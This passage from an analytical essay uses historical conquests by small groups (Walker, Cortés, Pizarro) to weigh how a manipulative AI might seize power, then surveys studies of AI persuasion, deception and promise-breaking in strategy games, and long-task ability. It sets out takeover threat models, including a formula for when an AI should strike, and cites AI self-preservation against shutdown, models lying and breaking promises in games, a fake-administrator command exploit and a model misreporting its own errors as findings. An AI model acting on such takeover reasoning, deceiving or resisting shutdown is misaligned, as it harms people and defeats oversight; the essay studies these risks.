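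Nicaragua had 25 chief executives between 1825 and 1854, when a new civil war began between the Liberals of León and the Conservatives of Granada. The Liberal leader, Francisco Castellón, agreed a contract for Walker to bring 300 men in return for land. The two men called the recruits "colonists" to get round an American law against filibustering. Walker arrived in June 1855 with only 56. He insisted that they form a separate unit outside the Liberal general's control, and Castellón agreed.

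Walker lost his first battle, at Rivas. In October, while the Conservative army was elsewhere, he took a steamer across Lake Nicaragua and captured Granada by surprise. This gave him control over leading Conservative families, and he used it to press the Conservative general into making peace. Patricio Rivas became president, but Walker commanded the army and held the real power. More than a thousand American recruits later joined him, according to American Heritage, and the United States recognised his government in May 1856.

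When a former president of Honduras asked Walker for troops to regain office, Walker refused, because he knew that sending Americans into Honduras would unite the other four Central American states against him. But he frightened them anyway. He told his envoy to Britain and the United States not to promise anything about how Nicaragua would treat its neighbours, and May concludes that he wanted to rule the whole region.

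Walker also told different audiences incompatible things. In Spanish, he addressed the people of León as fellow sons of liberty. In orders to his troops, he promised to save the country from "barbarian rule", and his supporters told American newspapers that they were fighting for the white race. He could not keep each message to its intended audience. Costa Rica's envoy in Washington complained to the State Department that the filibusters meant to establish "the supremacy of another race".

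In June 1856 Rivas and the minister of war broke with Walker and called for his overthrow. Walker made himself president in July, after an election widely regarded as fraudulent, and in September he legalised slavery to attract support from the American South. This lost him support in Central America and the northern United States. He also made an enemy of the shipping magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt by taking over the steamship line that had brought his recruits, and Vanderbilt helped finance Walker's opponents.

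Costa Rica had already beaten some of Walker's troops in March. Guatemala, El Salvador and Honduras now joined the war, and Nicaragua's Liberals and Conservatives made peace with each other to fight him. This time, the process that the threshold model describes worked against the newcomer. Costa Rican troops seized the river steamers and cut off his reinforcements. Walker surrendered to an American naval officer in May 1857. He tried to return several times, until the British navy captured him in 1860 and handed him to Honduras, where a firing squad shot him.

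Cortés's enemies also tried to build coalitions, but Walker's enemies had more time and better information. They were recognised states with diplomats abroad, and they shared a language and had once belonged to the same federation. They could see what had happened in Nicaragua while they still had armies of their own.

### Japan had heard the news

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post offered Japan as a test of the experience gap. They thought that Western powers in the 1850s had at least as large a technological lead over Japan as the conquistadors had over the peoples of the Americas, but that Japan's leaders were not at a disadvantage in diplomacy and strategy.

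When Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships to Edo Bay in 1853 and demanded relations, Japanese officials already knew a great deal about Western power. Dutch and Chinese merchants at Nagasaki had kept them informed about the First Opium War, which Britain won in 1842. That year the government relaxed its standing order to fire on foreign ships, and in 1844 the Dutch king warned the shogun, Japan's military ruler, about what might follow. Japan therefore had eleven years to respond to China's defeat before Perry arrived. The Incas had heard nothing about the Aztecs when Pizarro ambushed them at Cajamarca, also eleven years after the fall of Tenochtitlan.

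Japan's government signed unequal treaties instead of fighting a war it expected to lose. The domains of Satsuma and Chōshū fought Western warships in 1863 and 1864, lost, and then bought Western weapons. In the civil war of 1868–69, France had military advisers with the shogun's army, and British merchants had sold arms to his opponents, so foreigners had the kind of opening Clive had used. But the last shogun rejected French encouragement to keep fighting and gave up his capital without a battle. The new government built a conscript army and modern industry.

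The contributor was wrong that Japan avoided regime change, since the shogunate fell in 1868, but the leaders who replaced it were Japanese and kept the country independent. The case is only moderate evidence for the experience gap, because the Western powers mainly wanted trade and none seriously tried to conquer Japan.

### Why coups succeed more often

Nobody has compiled a complete list of small-group conquests, but political scientists have counted coups. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They compared 14 earlier datasets, checked the events against news reports and found 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded.

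The failure rate depends on what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. That means 46 per cent of attempts failed, or 59 per cent if conspiracies count as failures. Powell and Thyne leave out conspiracies, partly because governments often invent them to justify repression.

These figures do not apply to invaders. An officer who plans a coup already commands soldiers, knows the people guarding the president and can expect officials to keep obeying whoever holds the office. Cortés had to find his supporters among strangers. Powell and Thyne also count only coups in which any foreigners played a supporting role, and exclude attacks led by foreign governments or mercenaries. They include the 1953 coup in Iran, which the CIA supported, but not Tanzania's overthrow of Idi Amin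 in 1979.

Plotters also choose when to act. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that nobody would stage a coup without some assurance of success, because failure can mean prison, exile or death. It counts 491 coup attempts since 1950, in a period covering more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year). The success rate of about half therefore reflects only the rare occasions when plotters thought the odds were good enough, and an officer who tried at a random moment would probably do much worse.

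An attempt can also count as a success in these data without amounting to a takeover. Powell and Thyne require the plotters to hold power for only seven days. Powell's updated list includes an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and notes that the outcome would follow within a week. Walker would easily have passed a seven-day test, but his opponents still had a realistic chance of removing him and eventually did so.

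### Getting in and staying in

The failed expeditions differ in how far they got.

| Attempt | Ruler the attackers could use | Local allies | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narváez in Florida, 1528 | None with wide authority | None | Apalachee and others |
| De Soto, 1539–43 | Many chiefs, each with limited territory | None that lasted | Separate chiefdoms |
| Montejo in Yucatán, 1527–35 | None over the whole peninsula | Some provinces | Other provinces |
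| Portuguese off Guangdong, 1521–22 | None within reach | No important faction | A united empire |
| Portuguese in Kandy, 1594 | Queen they had enthroned | Most deserted | Supporters of a rival king |
| Spanish in Cambodia, 1596–99 | King they had helped to enthrone | The king, who was weak | Malay and Cham soldiers |
| Walker in Nicaragua, 1855–57 | President, until June 1856 | Liberals, until June 1856 | Four neighbours and both Nicaraguan parties |

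In Florida, Yucatán and Guangdong, the attackers never controlled anyone who could hand the country over to them. In Kandy, Cambodia and Nicaragua, they gained control of such a person by exploiting a disputed throne or a civil war, but lost because they could not keep their allies or get enough reinforcements. Deception was more useful for gaining power than for keeping it. In Cambodia, Ruiz and Veloso were able to kill one king and install another, but doing so did not provide them with an army.

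Cortés and Pizarro kept finding allies who needed them and kept receiving reinforcements. Their opponents might have done better if they had been warned earlier, as Japan was, or had formed a coalition before the Spanish were strong.

### What would a success rate show?

The seven failures and four successes in the table do not give a failure rate, because neither group is a random sample. Successes are also better documented. A small party that vanished in its first month may have left no trace, while the conquest of Mexico has been written about extensively. The rate would also depend on whether we count each campaign or the final outcome, since the Montejo family failed in two campaigns out of three but eventually took most of Yucatán.

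Kokotajlo's main claim needs only one sound case, so no plausible failure rate would refute it. The failures do more to weaken his argument that three such victories were too many to be luck. If many similar expeditions set out, fewer of the victories need a special explanation, such as superior cunning or experience. The record suggests that expeditions succeeded or failed partly because of the politics of the places they attacked.

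A low rate would also be less reassuring than it sounds if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attackers need to succeed only once, their overall chance is slightly better than even after seven attempts and 88 per cent after twenty.

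Real attempts are not independent, because both sides learn. Pizarro reached Cajamarca on his third expedition, and Albuquerque took Hormuz and Goa for good on his second try at each. After de Soto failed in Florida, colonies under Luna and Villafañe failed too, and the Crown banned permanent settlement there, as the National Park Service recounts. The Crown changed its mind when a French fort threatened Spanish treasure fleets, and Spain founded St. Augustine in 1565. Walker's later expeditions did worse than his first, because governments were watching for him.

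The number of AI takeover attempts would depend on what people did after the first failure. They might shut down the system responsible and correct the fault in similar systems. But many more attempts could follow if many developers were running capable systems, or if nobody recognised the first failure as a takeover attempt.

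## How much competence would a manipulative AI need?

The failed expeditions help show which tasks a small force had to do well itself and which it could leave to allies. In Mexico and Peru, allies supplied most of the soldiers, food and transport, and in Bengal the conquerors took over a working tax system. The newcomers themselves had to judge whom to trust, hold their own group together, choose when to break with an ally, and fight well enough to be worth joining.

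### What the conquerors did and what their allies did

| Task | Who mostly did it in the successful conquests | A case where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whom to trust | The leader, with advice from allies and interpreters | The Portuguese in Kandy killed their own Sinhalese commander over a planted letter |
| Keeping the newcomers together | The leader | Spaniards in Paraguay split into factions and deposed their governors |
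| Choosing when to break with a partner | The leader | Walker made himself president while his neighbours were uniting against him |
| Fighting | Newcomers in the hardest fighting, allies for numbers | Albuquerque attacked Aden with no local partner and gave up the same day |
| Finding food, porters and guides | Allies | Narváez ran short of food in Florida after losing touch with his ships |
| Governing and collecting taxes | Existing local officials | De Soto found no chief with authority beyond his own territory |

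The Spaniards relied on others for support work and government as well as fighting. According to Dyck, Rinke's history of the war in Mexico credits Indigenous cooks and porters, enslaved Taínos and Africans, and Spanish women, who scouted, spied, dug canals and built huts. A 2018 review of Restall's work in The New York Review of Books says the Spaniards lacked the money, men and technology to rule Mexico in 1521, so Indigenous nobles kept their rank and went on running their cities. In 1620, Aztec nobles still governed Mexico City under a Spanish viceroy.

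The Spaniards were harder to hold together than a regular army. *Patterns in Early Spanish Overseas Expansion* (Kicza, 1992) describes their expeditions as private companies. Few of the men had been soldiers, and they had no military ranks or serious training. A well-equipped man usually received one share of the profits and a horseman two. The leader had often mortgaged his property to pay for the expedition. Leaders gave the important posts to relatives and men from their home provinces. The men cooperated when they faced an attack or expected great wealth, but when things went badly they rebelled or left in separate groups.

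Some of Cortés and Pizarro's competence therefore came from Spanish institutions. The shares gave each man a reason to stay, and Spanish law offered a way to escape a superior's authority. Kicza writes that when an expedition found a rich country, its members normally founded a town, had the town declare itself independent of the governor who had sent them, and asked the king to approve. Cortés did this at Veracruz.

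Newcomers could sometimes gain allies with very little skill. In the 1530s, most of the men on Pedro de Mendoza's expedition to the Río de la Plata died within a year from disease, hunger or attacks. The survivors fled upriver to the Guaraní, who faced constant attacks from their neighbours and saw the Spaniards as useful allies. The alliance lasted even though the Spaniards in Paraguay were soon fighting each other.

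### Where did the skill come from?

Kokotajlo attributes the conquerors' shrewdness mainly to the experience gap. He thinks practice had taught them when they could get away with breaking their word and which outrages people would tolerate.

Pizarro's career fits the explanation well. He had been in the Americas since at least 1509, and in 1513 he crossed the isthmus of Panama with Vasco Núñez de Balboa, who, according to one chronicler, won over some thirty chiefs. Balboa could be extremely cruel, but he usually sought agreements because they served his interests. Pizarro later saw a new governor's men destroy these alliances by raiding the same chiefs. The governor turned against Balboa and sent Pizarro to arrest him. Pizarro's first two voyages towards Peru conquered nothing, but on the second he reached the Inca port of Tumbes. Two of his men stayed there to learn the language, and he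 took home two boys to train as interpreters. He visited Spain in 1528, when Cortés was also there. By most accounts they met, but nobody recorded what Cortés told him.

Seizing a local ruler was a familiar technique by the time Cortés captured Moctezuma and Pizarro captured Atahualpa. Kicza calls it the Spaniards' standard approach since the conquest of the Canary Islands in the fifteenth century, and notes that the chroniclers did not treat either capture as a great innovation. The Portuguese were similarly experienced, having captured ports and built forts in Africa for nearly a century before Albuquerque first attacked Hormuz.

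Cortés's competence is harder to judge. He spent fifteen years in Hispaniola and Cuba, where he worked as a notary and as the governor's secretary and used forced Indigenous labour to look for gold. The New York Review of Books reports Restall's view that Cortés joined no expeditions in those years and was "an ordinary man of ordinary abilities", though in older biographies he takes part in the conquest of Cuba. According to Kirkus Reviews, however, Restall portrays him as a shrewd politician who had built up power and influence in Cuba. Rinke credits him with charisma and a talent for organising, but considers him typical of the minor nobles who went to the Americas to make their fortunes.

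If Restall is right, Cortés had little practice at conquest and must have relied on what others had learned. His own experience was in law, paperwork and colonial politics, all of which he used against the governor of Cuba. The publisher of James Lockhart's *The Men of Cajamarca* calls Pizarro's followers "quite unexceptional" before the ambush, a fair sample of the Spaniards who joined such expeditions. This kind of competence at takeover seems to have been fairly common in the Spanish Caribbean. Narváez, de Soto and Montejo probably had it too, but they still failed.

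### Could they have learned it from books?

Jared Diamond gives more weight to writing. In an excerpt from *Guns, Germs, and Steel* on PBS's website, he argues that literacy helps explain why Atahualpa walked into the trap at Cajamarca. Atahualpa knew about the Spaniards mainly from an envoy who had spent two days with them when they were at their most disorganised. The envoy told him that they were not fighting men and that 200 helpers would be enough to tie them all up. Spaniards began conquering Panama, about 600 miles from the Inca frontier, in 1510, but no news of them seems to have reached the Incas until 1527.

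The Spaniards, by contrast, had books about distant peoples and thousands of years of European history. In the television series based on his book, Diamond calls a library in Salamanca a repository of dirty tricks. PBS's *The Story Of... Writing*, a companion page to the series, claims that Pizarro and his men pored over Cortés's best-selling account of his conquest.

Pizarro could not read. Diamond concedes this but answers that Pizarro "belonged to a literate tradition". Critics in the online discussion of Kokotajlo's post replied that Cortés's victory was recent and famous, so Pizarro would have known its outline even if the Spanish had had no writing. They added that the Mexica had writing, which did not stop the Spaniards from capturing their emperor, and that European rulers walked into ambushes too. Covey points out that Pizarro's men knew about taking noble hostages from ballads about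 heroes such as El Cid, which people could learn by ear. Kokotajlo agreed that literacy mattered little and that the Spaniards' earlier conquests were crucial.

The critics have the stronger argument about Pizarro's illiteracy, because the main lesson he took from Cortés, to seize the ruler and give orders through him, is simple enough to pass on by word of mouth. His illiteracy alone does not settle the question, since other people could read to him, and at least twelve of the 168 men at Cajamarca were clerks. Diamond's point about Atahualpa's ignorance is stronger. Atahualpa had his envoy's report on Pizarro's men, but he knew almost nothing about the Spaniards' earlier conquests further north.

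The dispute bears on what an AI could learn from text. Anyone can find the general plan of a small-group conquest in Cortés's letters or *The Prince*. De Soto knew the plan from practice and still failed, because he used it in a region where none of the leaders he captured had wide authority. Judging how one country differs from the last, or which of two informants is lying, is much harder to learn from text.

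The written record is also misleading. Cortés told his king that he had ruled through Moctezuma for months, a claim historians now doubt. If they are right, Pizarro copied a method that had never worked as Cortés described. It worked in Peru because Atahualpa's generals kept obeying him after his capture. An AI that learned from such accounts would learn mostly from winners with reasons to exaggerate, and would read little about expeditions that vanished. But modern histories correct some of these errors, and an AI could read those too.

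Kokotajlo raises the possibility that an AI's advantage in intelligence could bring the same benefits as an advantage in experience. An AI could also get practice and feedback from ordinary work, such as negotiating or managing projects. Tests of present systems are better evidence than history of how far they have made up for their lack of experience.

### From the conquistadors to AI

The argument about AI starts from the claim that the conquistadors had only a moderate edge, but others use the same history to illustrate overwhelming superiority. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks and others that if only one country had superintelligent AI, its rivals could be as badly outmatched as the Aztecs were by the conquistadors. That comparison fits the outcome better than the campaign, since Cortés was driven out of Tenochtitlan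 in 1520 and needed a huge Indigenous army to take it the next year. Still, he had a large advantage in open battle, so "moderate" is fair only as a description of his overall position.

Kokotajlo next supposes that an AI could be about as cunning and experienced, relative to its opponents, as the conquerors were relative to theirs. However, cunning covers several abilities, and an AI might be much better than people at persuasion but worse at judging whom to rely on. Its opponents might also have AI systems advising them.

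The third step is that human allies would supply the labor and institutions the AI lacked. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accepts that a rogue AI would depend on human industry for energy and hardware. It argues that a very persuasive AI could still have great influence, especially where power is concentrated, and might offer a dictator technological or political advantages in return for help. Clive's success in Bengal supports this, since he had to deal with only a few bankers and generals.

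The time it takes to build trust might limit an AI's ability to form alliances. But *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that states might use AI to do without the relationships and local presence that normally take decades to develop. It also observes that groups can cooperate without a shared ideology if an exchange benefits both. The conquests offer some support for the second point. Cortés allied with Tlaxcala within five months of landing, soon after fighting its army, although the East India Company had traded in Bengal for decades before Plassey. Shared interests did not guarantee loyalty, however, as the Portuguese found at Kandy.

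The last step in Kokotajlo's scenario is the weakest, because he does not explain how advice turns into command. He imagines a war between human factions in which the side with AI advisers wins, and by the end the advisers have "somehow" become the real rulers, with obedient humans putting down rebellions by the rest. Cortés depended on Malintzin for almost everything he learned from Nahuatl speakers, yet she never commanded the expedition. Clive and Walker, who did take power from their partners, had troops of their own. Being indispensable is not enough to give an AI adviser control, but it might gain control if people came to follow its instructions directly and expected everyone else to do the same.

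If all four steps hold, a manipulative AI would need less than general superiority over humans. It would have to choose its collaborators well and keep them working together, but it would not have to be a better general, engineer or administrator than they were.

### Numbers instead of cunning

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He argues that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they coordinated. Training an advanced AI takes far more computing power than running it, so he calculates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age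 population. The copies could then earn money to pay for more copies.

Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AI systems want to overthrow humanity, and leaves the question of why for elsewhere. He thinks they might recruit human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises. He also doubts that people would get much useful warning, because in civil wars and revolutions people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to act together. The threshold model predicts the same kind of sudden change.

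Karnofsky's argument doesn't require superhuman cunning, but it still requires a great deal of competence. Each copy of the AI would have roughly the research and planning skills of a human expert, so together the copies would have most of the abilities that Cortés had to get from other people. They would also no longer be a small group. The argument therefore gives little support to the idea that an AI could take over mainly by persuading people to help it, though it does show that an AI could do without superhuman skill in any one field.

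### Small groups of people who use AI to seize power

Other recent work considers people who use AI to take power for themselves. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A leader would no longer need their support if obedient AI systems replaced enough of them. The report also warns that developers could give systems secret loyalties, and that a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also argues that a small group could carry out an AI-enabled coup, whereas traditional coups need many conspirators.

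AI in these scenarios replaces human allies instead of recruiting them as the conquistadors did, so it needs much more competence. Forethought envisions systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as strategic planning, weapons development, persuasion and cyberattack, and can also control robots. In April 2025, it described such abilities as far beyond those of existing AI.

The Spaniards won the war in Mexico by recruiting Indigenous allies, but according to The New York Review of Books, their lasting control was largely due to what happened afterwards. Epidemics and forced labour killed about 90 per cent of the Indigenous population over eighty years. Settlers, enslaved Africans and others took their place, and the Indigenous nobles became irrelevant. An AI that took power with human help might similarly depend on its allies at first, then less as machines took over their work.

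A coup by humans could also make a later AI takeover easier. Forethought warns that if the AI systems were secretly pursuing their own aims, the coup's leaders might hold power only until the systems seized it themselves. A reader's comment in the online discussion *AI-enabled coups* explains that anyone who seizes power this way has to trust the AI and cannot easily use other people to control it. The leaders would contribute their authority and access to institutions, and would already have removed many of the people who could have stopped the AI. This is one possible way for Kokotajlo's advisers to become rulers, but it would not be easy, since the systems would first have to be capable enough to make the coup succeed.

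### Striking too early

An AI might attack before it was competent enough to be confident of winning. The economist James Miller sees Cortés as an example. The Mexica could have defeated him if events had gone slightly differently, and a stronger Spanish force would have had better odds later. But if Cortés had waited, another Spaniard might have conquered Mexico first.

Miller imagines several groups of AI systems in similar positions, all growing stronger relative to humans. Each would have a better chance against humans if it waited, but another group might act first. Human allies could improve one group's immediate chances and so tempt it to attack sooner.

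A simple calculation shows how this might work. Suppose that a group has a probability *p* of winning now and *q* if it waits, and that there is a probability *r* that a rival will take over in the meantime. If it cares only about winning, it should attack now when

*p* > (1 − *r*) × *q*.

If an AI has a 30 per cent chance of taking over now and would have an 80 per cent chance later, it should wait unless the risk from rivals is above 62.5 per cent. If human allies raise its present chance to 50 per cent without changing the later one, it should attack now if that risk is above 37.5 per cent.

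The prospect of being replaced could have the same effect as rivalry. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an AI that knows people are about to shut it down or replace it with a new version, and so has to act to preserve itself and its goals. Such a system might act even if it were very unlikely to succeed.

Early attempts could therefore fail even if the attackers judged their abilities correctly, and people might learn from the failure. But a premature attempt can also succeed, as Cortés's did. Miller acknowledges that his comparison assumes, among other things, that rival AI groups exist, that some expect to fall behind, and that none suddenly becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

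### Which skills can be borrowed?

An AI could rely on allies for many of the same skills that Cortés did. Allies can fight, build, find supplies, govern and explain local politics. They can even suggest a strategy, as the Totonacs did when they advised Cortés to seek an alliance with Tlaxcala.

Judgement about whom to trust is much harder to get from others, because anyone who takes advice has to decide whether to trust the adviser. The Tlaxcalans and Moctezuma's envoys each warned Cortés that the other would betray him, and he had to decide for himself whom to believe. Skill at deceiving helps only partly, because a coalition leader needs to know not just what people want to hear but also what they will do when their interests change. Walker was good at telling different audiences what they wanted to hear, but he misjudged both his Nicaraguan allies and his neighbours.

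A newcomer also needs something to offer. The Spaniards had horsemen and steel, and Clive had disciplined infantry. An AI might offer money, technical help or military software, but it would have to be good at providing at least one thing its allies valued and could not easily get elsewhere.

A manipulative AI would have to decide for itself when to break with an ally, but the timing may not always need to be precise. Tlaxcala lost much of its independence gradually, as Spanish settlers and officials arrived, rather than through one decisive betrayal. An AI might not need very precise timing either if its position improved steadily while it needed its allies less.

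An AI whose main talent was persuasion would probably resemble Walker more than Cortés. It might exploit a civil conflict to gain power and do great harm, but have trouble keeping its allies once their interests diverged from its own. To do better, it would need sound judgement about people and some strength that its allies feared or wanted on their side. It could have both without being better than humans at most other things.

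## How do present AI systems compare on those skills?

Researchers have measured some of the simpler abilities an AI would need to recruit an army of allies and hold it together, but nobody has tested whether an AI could do so. Since 2025, researchers have run large experiments on how well chatbots change people's minds, watched AI systems make and break promises in strategy games, and estimated the length of the tasks these systems can finish on their own.

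### Persuading strangers

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, in which 76,977 adults in Britain each talked with one of 19 AI language models between December 2024 and May 2025. In each conversation, the model had instructions to argue for one side of a political issue from a list of 707. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

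The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions 9.4 points more than in a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

The researchers also compared ways of making a model more persuasive.

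| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of 12 or more draft replies (open models) | +2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | +2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 |
| Information about the person | +0.4 |
| Instructions to use made-up facts, instead of just facts | −0.7 (could be chance) |

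The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but they became less accurate as they made more of them. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to use facts, against 78 per cent under other instructions. But a model told to invent facts persuaded no better than one told to use real ones, so the errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

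Conquerors needed to get people to act, not only to agree with them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but the effects on attitudes and on signing were uncorrelated. People who felt they had learned more changed their opinions more, but were not especially likely to sign. A model that is good at winning arguments may therefore not be equally good at recruiting.

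The evidence that chatbots are more persuasive than humans is weaker. In an experiment with 5,267 people, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot did no better than the videos, and slightly worse on one of the two measures. Newer models may well do better. A short video is also a poor substitute for a human negotiator, who can listen and answer questions.

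Participants in these experiments had little to lose by changing their minds, whereas Mir Jafar risked his life when he agreed to betray the nawab of Bengal. He also had weeks to reconsider, could ask other people about Clive, and knew that Clive's troops had already frightened the nawab into a settlement. An average shift of nine points among strangers is weak evidence that a model could talk a particular general into treason.

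Small shifts might matter more to an AI that sought mass support. In the threshold model, a slight change in many people's willingness to join can decide whether a movement grows or dies out. But the AI would first have to hold their attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through long political discussions with a chatbot outside a paid survey.

### Making and breaking alliances

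The board game Diplomacy comes closer to the politics of a conquest. Seven players each control a European power, negotiate in private, and then reveal their moves at the same time. A player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres (*Should I Trust You?*, 2025), so allies usually have to turn on each other eventually.

Meta's Cicero reached human level at the game Diplomacy in 2022, but it needed special training on games between people and a separate planning system. General-purpose models struggled for some time afterwards. *SPIN-Bench* (March 2025) found that only three of the models tested could finish even a minimal single-player version of the game.

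By August 2025, general-purpose models were playing the whole game of Diplomacy, including the negotiations (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025, *Democratizing Diplomacy*). Some of the improvement came from describing the board to the models more clearly. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small and fairly weak model. The score rewarded surviving, holding supply centres and winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored 41.2, the Chinese model Kimi K2 40.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 39.5. These differences are too small to establish a ranking, but all three clearly beat the smallest models, which scored around 30.

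Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51 per cent. Yet the two had similar scores, so breaking promises more often brought Kimi K2 no obvious benefit.

Some of these broken promises were probably mistakes. Another AI model judged whether each promise had been kept, and it counted a failure to act as a breach. Models broke between 66 and 76 per cent of their promises to support another player's units, but only 10 to 30 per cent of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models kept the promises that required the least sacrifice. But general-purpose models also often got support orders wrong, which would look the same as deliberate betrayal, while staying neutral may require no order at all.

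The other players stayed on good terms with o3 even as its army grew, which is unusual in these games. When the researchers removed the negotiations, o3's winning margin over Kimi K2 rose from 0.65 points to 3.1. They suspect that good relations had made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory. If so, o3 could keep allies but was poor at choosing when to abandon them, and a conqueror could not easily delegate that decision.

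In a separate test, Duffy and colleagues made every other player consider Turkey an enemy and gave Turkey one round of talks to improve relations. Lies worked 11 per cent of the time, and appeals to reason, fairness or empathy achieved very little. A fake administrator's command telling the other model it had to obey worked 31 per cent of the time. This trick exploits a weakness of the small model that received the command, and few human rulers would have fallen for it.

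### Does deception win games?

Language models often deceive in other games as well. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a game about shared resources announced what they would do next, and 44 per cent of the announcements were false even though the agents had no permission to lie. With permission, 65 per cent were false. Most of the increase came from agents announcing an attack on one target and then attacking another.

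How often AI agents break their commitments depends more on the game than on the model. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tested three models in six games, and every model almost never broke its commitments in some games and almost always broke them in others. In some conditions, more than 90 per cent of the breaches appeared beforehand in the agents' private plans, so they were deliberate. But how often agents broke their commitments did not predict how well they did. In one game, agents based on Meta's Llama broke 98 per cent of their commitments but mostly cooperated, whatever they had announced, and earned an average of 2.99. Agents based on an OpenAI model broke 97 per cent in the same game and earned an average of 2.00.

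Other studies also give little evidence that models win more by lying more. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models played 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid discovery. The models mostly gave evasive answers rather than outright lies, and deception rarely improved their chances of winning. In the bidding games of *Evolving Deception* (2026), one group of strong models won 80 per cent of the time when their instructions did not mention deception, but only 66 per cent when the instructions allowed it and they lied more. Overall, though, the paper concludes that deception wins once agents can change their strategies through repeated play.

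One reason for the poor results may be that the other players expect lies. *Age of LLM* (2026) reports 54 matches of a two-player war game between 15 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked first and was undefeated in its seven matches. The models sent each other many proposals but almost never trusted them, and they agreed on peace only once. Ultimatums were the only diplomatic messages that led to victory, and Cortés's offers also worked better when he had horsemen to back them up.

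There is less evidence on whether models can tell when someone is deceiving them, a skill that was at least as important to Cortés. *Deception and Communication* reviews earlier research in which models trained to reason step by step were often very good at deceiving but worse at detecting deception. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison between language models and national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and did not account for real differences between opponents. Those models are now old, but ignoring such differences is a serious weakness for anybody building a coalition.

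All these games are much simpler than a conquest. The rules are fixed, no player can die, and a betrayed partner usually forgets the betrayal when the next game begins. In Diplomacy, partners can check a promise as soon as the players reveal their orders. Clive's false treaty, by contrast, only had to fool Omichund until the battle was over, so games may understate how useful a lie can be when it takes weeks to discover. They also leave out the damage to a liar's reputation, which helped to ruin Walker.

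### Carrying out long plans

Cortés needed more than two years of planning under uncertainty, with several changes of plan, to take Tenochtitlan. The closest measure of this skill in AI is the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines it as the time people need for software tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, not to how long the AI works.

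Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

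The pace of improvement is better established than any one system's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under different assumptions. But the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, mainly because people differ so much in how fast they work. Fithian adds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI systems than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

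Progress has been slower where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rated the best recent models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below" it for models a year earlier.

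Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, ran a more practical test by giving models its own staff's work, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. It judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported 82 per cent for Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models in that round fully met the standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

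The mistakes were often failures of judgement. In the October round, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the length limit for their answers too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. A commander who misread his own mistakes in this way would soon be in trouble. In November, models tended to settle for their first attempt and to prefer their own work to better work by people.

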